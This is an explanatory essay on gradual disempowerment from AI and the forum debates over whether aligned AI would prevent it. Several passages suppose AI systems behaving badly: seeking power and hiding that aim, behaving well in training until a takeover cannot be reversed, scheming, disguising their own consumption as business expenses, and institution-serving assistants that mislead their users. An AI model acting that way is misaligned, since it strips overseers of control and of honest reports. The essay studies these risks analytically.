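# Gradual disempowerment as an objection to AI risk strategies focused on takeover

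## The argument that humans could lose control without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept and argued that the loss could become permanent without AI systems ever seizing power. They argued that a permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Their paper first appeared in January 2025. In July, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a revised version titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It was published as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experimental results.

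Most earlier work on existential risk from AI focused on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, usually in a fairly sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this worry to two theses: that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its final goals, and that very different goals call for similar means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what the people it is meant to serve want, would therefore have reason to seek power. It might also hide this aim. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, pointed out that a system seeking influence would do well in training, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. If such a system became capable enough, it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone stopped it.

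Takeover-focused strategies try to prevent an AI takeover, chiefly by aligning, testing and restraining the most capable systems. This work has produced methods for keeping AI honest, tests for autonomy and dangerous capabilities, and safety frameworks that tie a developer's decisions to the results of those tests.

### Earlier accounts of a slow loss

The idea that humans might lose control gradually predates the 2025 paper. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) called some catastrophes "whimpers", including an evolutionary competition in which beings that spend resources on things people value, such as play, lose ground to beings that spend everything on growth. Christiano described AI that becomes ever better at goals people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while the goals they really care about gradually become unattainable. The first version of the 2025 paper cited that essay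 as a case against sudden disempowerment, but a commenter soon objected that the essay's second half describes sudden disempowerment, by influence-seeking systems that behave well only until recovery is impossible. Christiano also presented both halves as what happens if people fail to align AI with their intentions, so the essay is less similar to the 2025 argument than it looks. In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described an economy of automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer steer it. Kasirzadeh separated "decisive" risks, which are abrupt large-scale events, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as disinformation and surveillance weaken institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a collapse, and the economy could boom throughout.

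### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that the large systems people live in, such as markets and governments, serve human preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They call a society "aligned" if it broadly rewards and produces what people want, a much weaker standard than researchers usually apply to a single AI.

Their second claim is that two things keep economies, cultures and states serving people. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, meaning that these systems tend to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its population healthy and employed, whether or not anyone votes for that. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. No economy or state has ever run without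 people, so nobody has observed what happens when that need is gone, and it is easy to attribute the whole effect to voting and purchases.

The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken once the systems stop needing human labor and thought. The fourth is that existing faults would get worse, because where a system already rewards something bad for people, as when a media company profits from compulsive use, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than human staff did. The fifth is that the systems affect one another, so problems in one spread to others. The sixth is that humanity will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to keep itself alive.

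### Economy, culture and state

By the paper's figures, payments for labor come to about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and consumer spending to about 70%. Workers earn most of the income and do much of the buying, so firms that want revenue have to make things that ordinary people want and can afford. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms stop paying those wages, and buying power moves with the profits to the owners of AI, to governments, and to other firms ordering chips and electricity. Firms then produce what those buyers want. Nobody has to intend this. A manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty loses business to one who does not. In its lay summary, *Position* extends this point to decision-makers at every level and predicts that those who give in to pressure to remove humans will eventually displace those who resist.

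No one manages culture, and it changes through something closer to natural selection. Beliefs, customs and stories spread from person to person, and until now they have needed living people to carry them, which puts some limit on how harmful they can be. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Bostrom mentions as a very unlikely cause of extinction, hopes that people will stop reproducing. If such a creed won, it would run out of people to carry it. AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural material, and can stand in for friends. Once AI systems also form much of the audience, a cultural pattern could thrive by spreading among them, and its survival would no longer depend on the welfare of the people who hold it. This seems the most speculative of the mechanisms. The limit was never tight, since militarist ideologies have long flourished while killing many of the people who held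 them.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials also limit what a state can do, because it can only carry out policies that they understand and are willing to implement. If AI generated the revenue, fought the wars and ran the offices, states would no longer depend on their citizens in these ways, and elections would be the only means left of keeping governments responsive.

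The rentier state is a rough precedent for this part of the argument. Its government lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work, so it can buy off its citizens or ignore them. Political scientists have long associated oil wealth with unaccountable rule, and profits from AI could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that fund themselves mainly by taxing those profits will have little incentive to keep their citizens represented.

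It is hard to say how much the precedent proves, because no existing country has a state that can do without people entirely. Oil states still need people to police the streets and staff the ministries, so they show the effect of losing only one of several reasons to depend on people. Losing all of them could well be worse. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from, but most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

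### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose influence without becoming poor. In relative disempowerment, humans control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet their own needs. Suppose total output grows tenfold while the share under human control falls from 100% to 20%. People then have twice as much as before but only a fifth of the influence. If their share falls to 5%, they have half of what they started with.

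Bostrom made the same distinction between relative and absolute loss in 2002, and argued that the outcome depends on property rights. If property rights hold almost perfectly, those who spend resources unproductively fall behind only in relative terms. Otherwise, more efficient competitors take over their niche and they die out. For humans and AI, this means that whether a relative loss becomes absolute depends on whether laws keep protecting people who no longer have much influence over lawmakers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. They add that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms, so they consider extinction a plausible outcome. That conclusion depends on legal protection failing, since a fall in humanity's share would not be enough by itself.

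Both forms concern humanity as a whole. Power concentration is a different outcome because a few humans would still hold most of the power, even though the rest would lose theirs.

### Why the systems might not correct one another

A society's large systems already check one another, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. If the economy stopped serving people, voters could demand a share of the profits, and one might expect that to contain the damage.

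One reason to doubt this is that AI would affect the economy, the state and culture at the same time. If it replaces factory workers, civil servants and writers over the same years, then whichever system people hope to rely on will also be coming to depend on them less. States might also gain unprecedented influence over culture in that period, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

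A misaligned economy can also corrupt a healthy state that might otherwise correct it. Companies that profit from replacing people have an incentive to spend some of that profit on shifting policy and public opinion in favor of more replacement. If they succeed, their profits grow and they can spend more on influence.

Even a policy that protects people's incomes can leave them more dependent on the government. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. Nobody would go hungry, but people who used to earn wages, and could withhold their labor, would live on a payment that the government can cut. Their economic position would depend on their political position, at a time when the government needs them less than any government has needed its citizens before.

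A redistribution scheme may still work when people rely on it more heavily. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments, and politicians court them. But those countries depend on the work of the pensioners' children and grandchildren, whereas the redistribution scheme would have to work in a country that no longer depends on people's work.

### What follows for strategy

The objection to takeover-focused strategy can now take the form of an explicit argument:

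The first premise is that humans can lose their influence even if every AI system does what its developer or owner wants, because competition gives people and institutions reasons to replace human participation with AI.

The second premise is that humans would lose control through many separate decisions, most of them sensible for whoever makes them, so there would be no single event to prevent.

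Premise 3: The economy, culture and states depend on one another, so repairing one of them puts more weight on the others.

Premise 4: Takeover-focused strategy acts mainly on the behavior of individual AI systems and on the event of their seizing control.

Conclusion: Takeover-focused strategy is not sufficient to preserve human influence, even if it achieves everything it sets out to do.

Even if this conclusion is correct, preventing takeover is as necessary as before. The conclusion also does not settle how to divide money and researchers between the two problems, because that depends on probabilities the premises do not include. Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and governance aimed at the erosion of influence itself, but concede in the lay summary of *Position* that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

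Existing safety tools can miss gradual disempowerment. A test for dangerous capabilities checks whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or copy itself to another server. A model could pass every such test and still be a cheaper and better accountant than any human, and gradual disempowerment can result from AI replacing people in ordinary work like this. Safety frameworks that respond to test results would not be triggered. The public might not become alarmed either. In the slow scenario in *What failure looks like*, people do get richer for a while, informed observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognizes that they are not.

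The argument depends mostly on the premise that humans could lose control even if no AI misbehaves. The main objection from takeover-focused researchers is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would also warn them of this loss of control and help them prevent it. If so, aligning individual systems might be enough.

The term "gradual disempowerment" covers two claims of different strength. The stronger claim is that disempowerment follows even if each AI does what its developer wants. Researchers use "single-single alignment" to mean that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal wants. Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, makes the stronger claim more cautiously, saying that humanity may lose control even if efforts to prevent both power-seeking AI and scheming succeed. Power-seeking AI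 tries to gain or keep control over resources and people beyond what its task allows, and a scheming AI hides such aims from its developers.

The weak claim is that the same pressures make a takeover more likely. One of the paper's co-authors has said this is a good part of the reason for working on the subject, and compared the effect to that of races between AI developers. The more a society hands over to automated systems, the less a misaligned AI has left to seize, and the fewer people remain in a position to notice or resist. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order, finding that their automated forces ignore it, and then discovering that every means of responding depends on the same kind of machinery.

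The weak claim is much easier to accept because it requires only that growing dependence on AI makes mistakes harder to reverse. Someone who thinks well-aligned AI would look after human interests can agree with it. But it is not much of an objection to takeover-focused strategy, since it adds another cause of takeover to work on without changing the goal. The argument shows that preventing takeover would not be enough only if the strong claim is true.

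## Would aligned AI solve the problem? The exchange with Ryan Greenblatt

Soon after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed its strong claim on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt agreed that the arrival of powerful AI could go badly for a great many people, but doubted that humans as a whole would lose power if developers solved single-single alignment with a low alignment tax. The alignment tax is the speed, money or performance that someone gives up to make an AI aligned or to keep humans in control of it.

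Greenblatt's standard of alignment is fairly demanding, since it requires an AI to give honest and competent advice to anyone it serves. Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said the objection was obvious and that the paper had not directly addressed it. He granted that alignment in this sense might be enough.

### Why aligned AI might keep humans in power

Greenblatt expects people to ask capable AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to choose something else if the answer is total human disempowerment. They would not each need a personal AI representative, since any assistant that does not deliberately mislead its users could warn them. Humans also do not have to make the decisions themselves. A shareholder could leave every decision to an aligned AI and still choose how to spend the profits. Greenblatt makes an exception for problems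 that many people have to solve together, where warning each person may not be enough.

Another argument for the objection is strategy-stealing, the idea that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategy a rival uses to gain it. Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, divided among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

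The groups may be less effective than the AI at gaining long-term influence, because people also care about other things. In Christiano's example, humans spend only a tenth of their resources on long-term influence while the AI spends everything, so the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, some of which a majority could recover, for instance by taxing savers. Critics have added that humans argue among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and run their AI more cautiously than an unaligned system would run itself. Greenblatt accepted that such objections have some merit, but thought none would be decisive once everyone had a superintelligent, aligned representative and some physical protection against weapons such as engineered pathogens.

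Greenblatt also argued that selfishness would be enough to keep some humans in power. Shareholders, board members and officials want to hold on to what they have, so they will vote against arrangements that would take it away. They can do this without cooperating with anyone. Corruption and conflict waste resources, but they usually move power from some humans to others. Greenblatt conceded that, in principle, people pursuing power could harm one another so much that all humans end up with almost nothing while something nonhuman gains, but saw no plausible way for this to happen.

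This is a much weaker kind of reassurance than it may sound. Greenblatt thought it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition, and that everyone might quickly lose their jobs. One participant in the discussion compared a company that pays $5,000 a month for a human and $5,000 for five AI workers with a rival that spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the rival. Greenblatt did not dispute this, because it shows only that humans would stop being employees. They could still own the company, and those who did could feed everyone else cheaply, since feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output even now. (Whether control by a few owners should count as humans keeping power is a separate dispute, with Tom Davidson.)

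### The earlier dispute over automated companies

Greenblatt pointed to replies that Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, had written four years earlier. They were responding to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), which tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause. Most of the replies concerned the story in which an economy of automated companies gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

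Kosoy read these stories as ordinary misalignment, since the software that manages the companies does not serve its users or owners. If people had aligned AI, they could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. But Kosoy also noted that aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and would then need to be safe without being less capable. Kosoy suspected that safety without any loss of capability was impossible, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. Greenblatt relied on this reply, among others, even though Kosoy considered the loss of capability a serious difficulty.

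Christiano asked at what point an aligned company would go wrong, and why it would lose the ability to pay its shareholders, given that it would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its competitors. He argued that if oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should put as much effort into securing it as into building factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading.

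Critch answered that the board would have given up those meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects its course. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same, though every board wishes the others would stop. Critch therefore preferred to speak of degrees of alignment, and warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

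To Christiano, an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. By that standard, Critch's story shows owners knowingly accepting less alignment in order to compete, rather than aligned AI failing. A stricter definition of alignment does not remove their reason for doing so. They would stop only if check-ins no longer put them at much of a competitive disadvantage, or were no longer necessary.

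Carl Shulman, who also researches risks from advanced AI, thought governments would prevent such a race. A few powers, mainly China and the United States with its allies, control most of the world's AI and computing industry. With honest AI advisers, they would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill them too. They are few enough to bargain, and rich enough to stay ahead of smaller rivals even if alignment made their AI much more expensive. Shulman compared their motives to those that have kept nuclear powers from destroying one another. Critch still put the chance that a race between cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Both are personal estimates that Critch had lowered over the preceding three years.

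### Cooperation between aligned representatives

Duvenaud expected people to have warnings, but worried that they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" because avoiding it would mean giving up too much. In a multipolar trap, competition pushes each rival to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Companies, political factions and countries all compete, so an agreement at one level can fail because of pressure at another. Duvenaud's central uncertainty was whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

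Duvenaud's first example is an arms race between local governments, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they could also fail to reach a settlement even if each served its government faithfully. They might race to make binding commitments first, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of losing power later.

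The example is good evidence that alignment does not guarantee cooperation. But a failed negotiation leads most directly to waste or war, and Greenblatt had already allowed for both. The governments would all lose control only if something else also happened, such as each handing its forces to an AI it had not had time to check.

Duvenaud's other example is monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them, but other people and organizations in the city pursue their own growth. The advocates foresee the danger, but they cannot always earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and they gradually become a small and weak constituency. Rivals bid for the land and the government taxes it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell and then run out of money paying rent.

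The story assumes that the advocates remain at an economic disadvantage, which contradicts the strategy-stealing argument. If the advocates could invest as well as anyone else and send the returns to the monkeys, the monkeys would keep their share. The analogy explains how a lasting disadvantage could ruin those who have it, but gives little reason to expect aligned AI to have one. Duvenaud offered it as the closest simple analogy found so far and invited people to point out where it fails.

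In another comment, Duvenaud agreed with Greenblatt that AI systems aligned with a person or an organization would eventually start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment on behalf of the people they serve. But they may start too late or fail. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud still argued that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even for people whose personal AI is perfectly aligned with them.

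### Good advice and unwise users

The advice argument also assumes that people will want to hear the warning and will act on it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned this with what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", the idea that if people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences will not create any. Byrnes was undecided about how broadly this applies and wrote out the case on both sides.

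In his replies to Critch, Christiano inferred that if people end up miserable or dead despite having had the chance to change course, their AI was not aligned with them. Byrnes challenged this, pointing out that people want incompatible things. A person may want to survive, but also want to keep a cherished belief or avoid causing trouble. An AI that respects the immediate wish is still following that person's preferences, even if the person later suffers for it. The AI can also change what the person prefers by drawing attention to a choice's good or bad consequences.

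Developers could respond by building AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thought this might work, but the developers would then be supplying the wisdom. People who are not yet wise would have to choose such an AI over one that flatters them. The wiser AI would also change its users' minds by design, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping humans in control.

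A different answer applies strategy-stealing to the people who take good advice from their AI assistants, since they keep their influence while those who ignore it lose theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human control over the future might fall by a factor of 100, but not to zero, and the listeners could help others to do better. This argument works well enough for wealth, which each person can hold separately, but badly for treaties. A race to cut oversight would continue if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate an end to it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

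Greenblatt's argument depends most on very powerful people, who have strong reasons to listen to a warning that they are about to lose their power. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that they would not ask about this danger until the organizations they ran had already deceived them. A defender of the paper replied by imagining an assistant that confirms the danger and says only a massive reform of government would avert it. The assistant then declines to help with the reform, because that would be illegal and government overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. Such an AI would serve an institution instead of its user, so it is not a case of single-single alignment, but it may well be the kind of AI that people get.

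### The cost of speed and assurance

David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, expected that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, organizations that wait hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision will not survive the competition. He expected the winners to be leaders who put their immediate political survival first, and thought they might feel powerful even while handing over more and more decisions.

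Greenblatt answered the point about speed by arguing that if the AI is aligned, its owners lose nothing by letting it decide, so they need not slow it down. Krueger's objection succeeds only if handing over decisions remains risky even after researchers have learned to align AI.

Krueger argued that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, nobody can responsibly trust it without strong evidence that it is, and he expected such evidence to remain extremely costly. A company that skips the checks moves faster than one that does them. Krueger imagined an honest AI telling its owners that it can build a successor that will make them win, with a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. Some owners would accept, and the risk would compound with each new successor. If a company accepted seven such offers in a row and the risks were independent, the probability that all seven successors were aligned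 would be 0.9^7, or about 48%.

This seems the best reply, because it does not require people to ignore warnings or AI diplomats to bargain badly. It only requires that the checks are somewhat burdensome and that competitors can skip them. However, it ends with a misaligned AI in charge, which takeover-focused researchers already try to prevent.

### One-time and recurring taxes

Krueger illustrated the disagreement with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and after a week the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but adds the condition that its humans must be sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive, with its humans no longer in power.

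Greenblatt turned the teams into two AI companies. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power, and company B wants to maximize the resources that its humans control. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 months (B is three months behind) to +3 months, so each company has a 1/2 chance of being ahead before anyone spends time on alignment.

If researchers have already solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's. It lets B's humans decide how to use the resources in the long run and uses a tiny fraction of those resources to keep the humans alive, so B's chance of winning stays close to 1/2.

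Now suppose that alignment is unsolved, and that B spends a month on it with a 50% chance of success. B stays ahead only if its original lead was more than one month. That leaves the two months between +1 and +3, out of a range of six:

P(B wins with its humans in control) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The delay reduces B's chance of being ahead from 1/2 to 1/3. The alignment work has a 1/2 chance of failing, so B has a 1/6 chance of being ahead with an aligned AI. In the other five cases out of six, either A is ahead or B is ahead with an AI it failed to align.

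Those odds are terrible, but Greenblatt argued that B's humans lose for familiar reasons. B failed to align its AI, and the people at A did not care about keeping control. If the people at A had cared, the two companies could in principle have coordinated. Greenblatt therefore called this a misalignment failure and doubted that the paper's account of gradual disempowerment describes it well.

Greenblatt also regarded the month as a one-time loss. If B's work succeeds, B has AI systems that actively try to keep humans in power and to align themselves better, and those systems can take over the work of aligning their successors. Greenblatt counted the risk that they fail as part of the same one-time loss. He understood Krueger to expect a perpetual loss instead.

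B's chance of winning falls if it has to pause again. Suppose alignment work always succeeds, but B needs another month for each new generation of AI while A never pauses. After two pauses, B needs an original lead of more than two months, so its chance of winning is 1/6, and after three pauses it has no chance.

Whether the loss is one-time or recurring also matters when no winner takes everything. Suppose two rivals start with equal resources, and only one spends resources on alignment and human control. If that one loses 10% of its resources once and both then grow at the same rate, it ends up with about 47% of the total and its rival with 53%. If it instead falls behind by 10% every year for ten years, it ends up with about 35% as much as its rival, or 26% of the total. The gap keeps widening for as long as alignment and human control slow its growth.

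A careful rival can survive a recurring tax if the tax falls quickly. If the loss is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the careful rival's share never drops below about 45%. Much therefore depends on whether each generation of trusted AI makes the next one easier to check, and Greenblatt's view requires something like this. It is a reasonable hope, since AI can do alignment research too. But a more capable system may also be harder to check, and human deliberation causes a greater relative delay as AI gets faster.

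The tax reduces B's share only because its rival avoids it. If both lost 10% every year, each would still hold half of the total after ten years, however much growth they had given up. Duvenaud's question of whether smarter competitors cooperate more easily therefore matters far more if the tax recurs than if B bears it only once.

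## Would all humans lose power, or only most of them? The exchange with Tom Davidson

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that the owners of a reckless company would lose power when it outcompetes a cautious one. In rough notes published after a couple of days with the 2025 paper, he argued that the convincing versions of its scenario either rely on misalignment or end in power concentration. He therefore regards gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks, rather than as an important risk of its own.

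Davidson said he had not heard of a scenario that does not rely on misalignment, ends with all humans losing power, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as plausible as those two. Davidson accepted this and qualified his text, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether all humans could lose power without misalignment.

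Davidson did not expect things to go well for most people. He found it much more convincing that they would gradually lose power while those who own capital and control AI kept theirs. Nobody would have to stage a coup, because the elite could let competition run its course.

Much depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that he meant AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagreed even under the looser definition, saying that if AI resolved such conflicts as well as a fairly competent human would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

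### Roger's request for a concrete scenario

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on the paper. His argument relied on three features of today's world that he expected to last. Developers who try can keep their AI from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements. No powerful society gives AI strong rights, especially the right to own property, before it is fairly confident that AI shares human values. And no conflict between states becomes so bitter that risking humanity's destruction looks worthwhile. Roger argued that as long as these conditions hold, shareholders and politicians can see what their AI is doing and change it.

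Roger was not certain that it would hold. He gave a 20% chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme, and a 10% chance that it would tell serious lies for other reasons even if developers made some effort to prevent it. He also agreed that the feedback loops described in the paper would make any of these properties hard to recover once lost.

A co-author mostly accepted the three properties but could still imagine serious disempowerment. The co-author argued that companies do a lot of harm without telling outright lies, that AI could gain decision-making power in practice without any legal rights, and that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do. Roger answered that companies serve their shareholders anyway, and that the owners could probably spend the profits on art, or on filling the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to.

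Roger wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician ends up in charge. It would end with AI colonizing the stars in pursuit of values that no human holds while the remaining people starved. He could not see, for instance, why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people first. Another participant replied that an AI could act through a willing human's bank account, and that people often ignore good advice, as with climate change. The reply gave possible steps in such a story but not a complete one.

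### Ownership and the economy

Davidson accepted that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the human owners of capital, so the human share of income stays at 100%, however unevenly people divide it. He saw no reason for competition to push owners into letting AI hold capital, since, as Greenblatt also argued, owners can let AI make money for them without slowing it down.

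Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expected competition to drive their pay down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, because anyone with enough chips can run more of them. That would leave them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax it. For example, if AI wages made up 60% of all income and governments gave half of that to people, humans would still receive 70% of all income.

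A defender of the paper replied that this reasoning would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down toward their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage from their size. The defender also argued that taxing AI could be difficult, because an AI inside a company could pass off its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson had not considered this and found it a distinctive way for the economy to shift toward what AI wants, even if AI earned nothing.

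Kulveit's main answer was that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud replied that a worker who loses their savings can keep working, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson had suggested that governments could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody's income depended on a new political decision each year. A later government could still confiscate the funds. That would be a disaster for most people, but the wealth would then belong to whoever controls the government, so humans as a whole would lose it only if they had also lost control of the government.

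Owners might also miss out on the new wealth. Kulveit cited an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, on how hard it is to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. Index funds hold companies that are already on the stock market, and the largest gains may arise elsewhere. As an example, Duvenaud said that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. A stock-market listing would let them invest, but perhaps only after much of the growth is over.

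One commenter pointed out that such rules exclude AI at least as firmly as they exclude people. Duvenaud replied that the AI systems inside a successful new company could copy themselves quickly and build on their position. The commenter still saw no reason why these systems would gain influence faster than humans with the same access and AI assistance. Davidson's argument seems stronger, because when the law bars most people from the best investments, the gains go to those who are still allowed to invest.

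### Culture and what people want

Davidson expected that if humans kept most of the money, they would keep control of culture too. AI might produce nearly everything they watched and read, but they would choose what to pay for. People whom AI manipulated into wasting their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. A creed that favored human extinction would still have to appeal to wealthy people with a strong instinct to stay alive.

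Kulveit thought this relied too heavily on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Many preferences come from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape what people demand. His example was Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power often influence the American right through anonymous accounts. He thought they had influenced even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

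Davidson answered that AI accounts, unlike those people, would have human owners who could decide what they produce. But Duvenaud pointed out that people already publish clickbait because it pays, and he expected shareholders in competing clickbait companies to have their AI do the same. Owners would control their own accounts and collect the profits, but they would live in a culture that none of them had chosen.

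It is unclear how far this could change what the rich and powerful want. One commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to its privileges, because no writer on its own side was nearly as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. The commenter thought that even if groups that favor human control funded only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% could be about as engaging as the rest, and people might well prefer it. Davidson added that culture often changes radically because an older generation dies off, which he did not expect to happen here. A defender of the paper replied that old people lose most of their influence long before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that nearly everyone would soon be in that position.

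A more direct threat to the people at the top is successionism, the belief that AI should inherit the world from humans. Because successionism can take many forms, the same defender expected any given owner to find at least one of them more appealing than letting humans go on using substantial resources, even though a rich owner could keep humanity alive for a small part of a fortune. But all humans would lose power only if every important owner were persuaded or defeated, because a single holdout could keep some humans in control of something.

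### AI that serves institutions

Davidson found it hard to see how the people in charge of leading states and AI companies would lose power. Like Shulman, he expected honest AI advisers to warn these leaders where competition was leading, and thought the leaders, whom he counted in the dozens, were few enough to reach an agreement. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who breaks it. At worst, they could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, and afterwards control whatever those systems had won. Davidson did not count handing decisions to well-aligned AI as a loss, and compared human leaders who insist on deciding for themselves to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

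Kulveit rejected the idea that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation. He argued that the person nominally in charge often serves the organization more than it serves them, and he expected a government's AI to serve the government in the same way. Leaders would then approve decisions without really making them. If developers instead aligned the AI with one person, such as the American president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to fight that.

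A dictatorship is a case of power concentration, so the argument that all humans would lose power depends on AI that serves institutions. Davidson asked how such an AI would come to serve the state while bypassing the people running it, and why they would not notice and change its goals. He also asked why an AI faithful to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

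Duvenaud has sketched how all humans might lose power. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and people disagree about whether it should care about world peace or put domestic interests first. It is given muddled instructions, which rival factions then compete to edit. It ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence. The muddled instructions are plausible, but a faction that can edit an AI's instructions has power over it, so the scenario needs a further step in which even the winning faction loses that ability.

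Another reply from the paper's side was that leaders might take that step knowingly. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards, and rivals might have to take similar deals to keep up. They could try to agree not to, but they would first have to settle how to divide the gains from cooperating, which has no obviously correct answer. Davidson thought this scenario involved misalignment, since a ruler with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represents the ruler's interests. The co-author denied this, but added that the deeper worry was a large alignment tax.

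### Kings, aristocrats and organized resistance

Some people in British history kept their titles but lost their power. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly did not share in a giant new source of wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. Kulveit noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king now has little say in what they are or how the government spends them.

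One commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was replaced by a successor who accepted much tighter limits. Revolutions followed in America and France, so when Parliament later asked British kings to give up their remaining power, they knew what might happen if they refused. The commenter thought the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

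The aristocrats are a better example, because nobody took the new industrial wealth from them by force. But many of them profited from it through coal under their estates or rents in growing cities, and the Grosvenor family, which owns much of Mayfair in London, is still among the richest in Britain. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its power to block most laws after the government threatened to appoint enough new members to outvote the existing ones, and there was no bloodshed. Kings and aristocrats lost power to manufacturers, voters and politicians, who were also human, so the precedent fits Davidson's view at least as well as Kulveit's.

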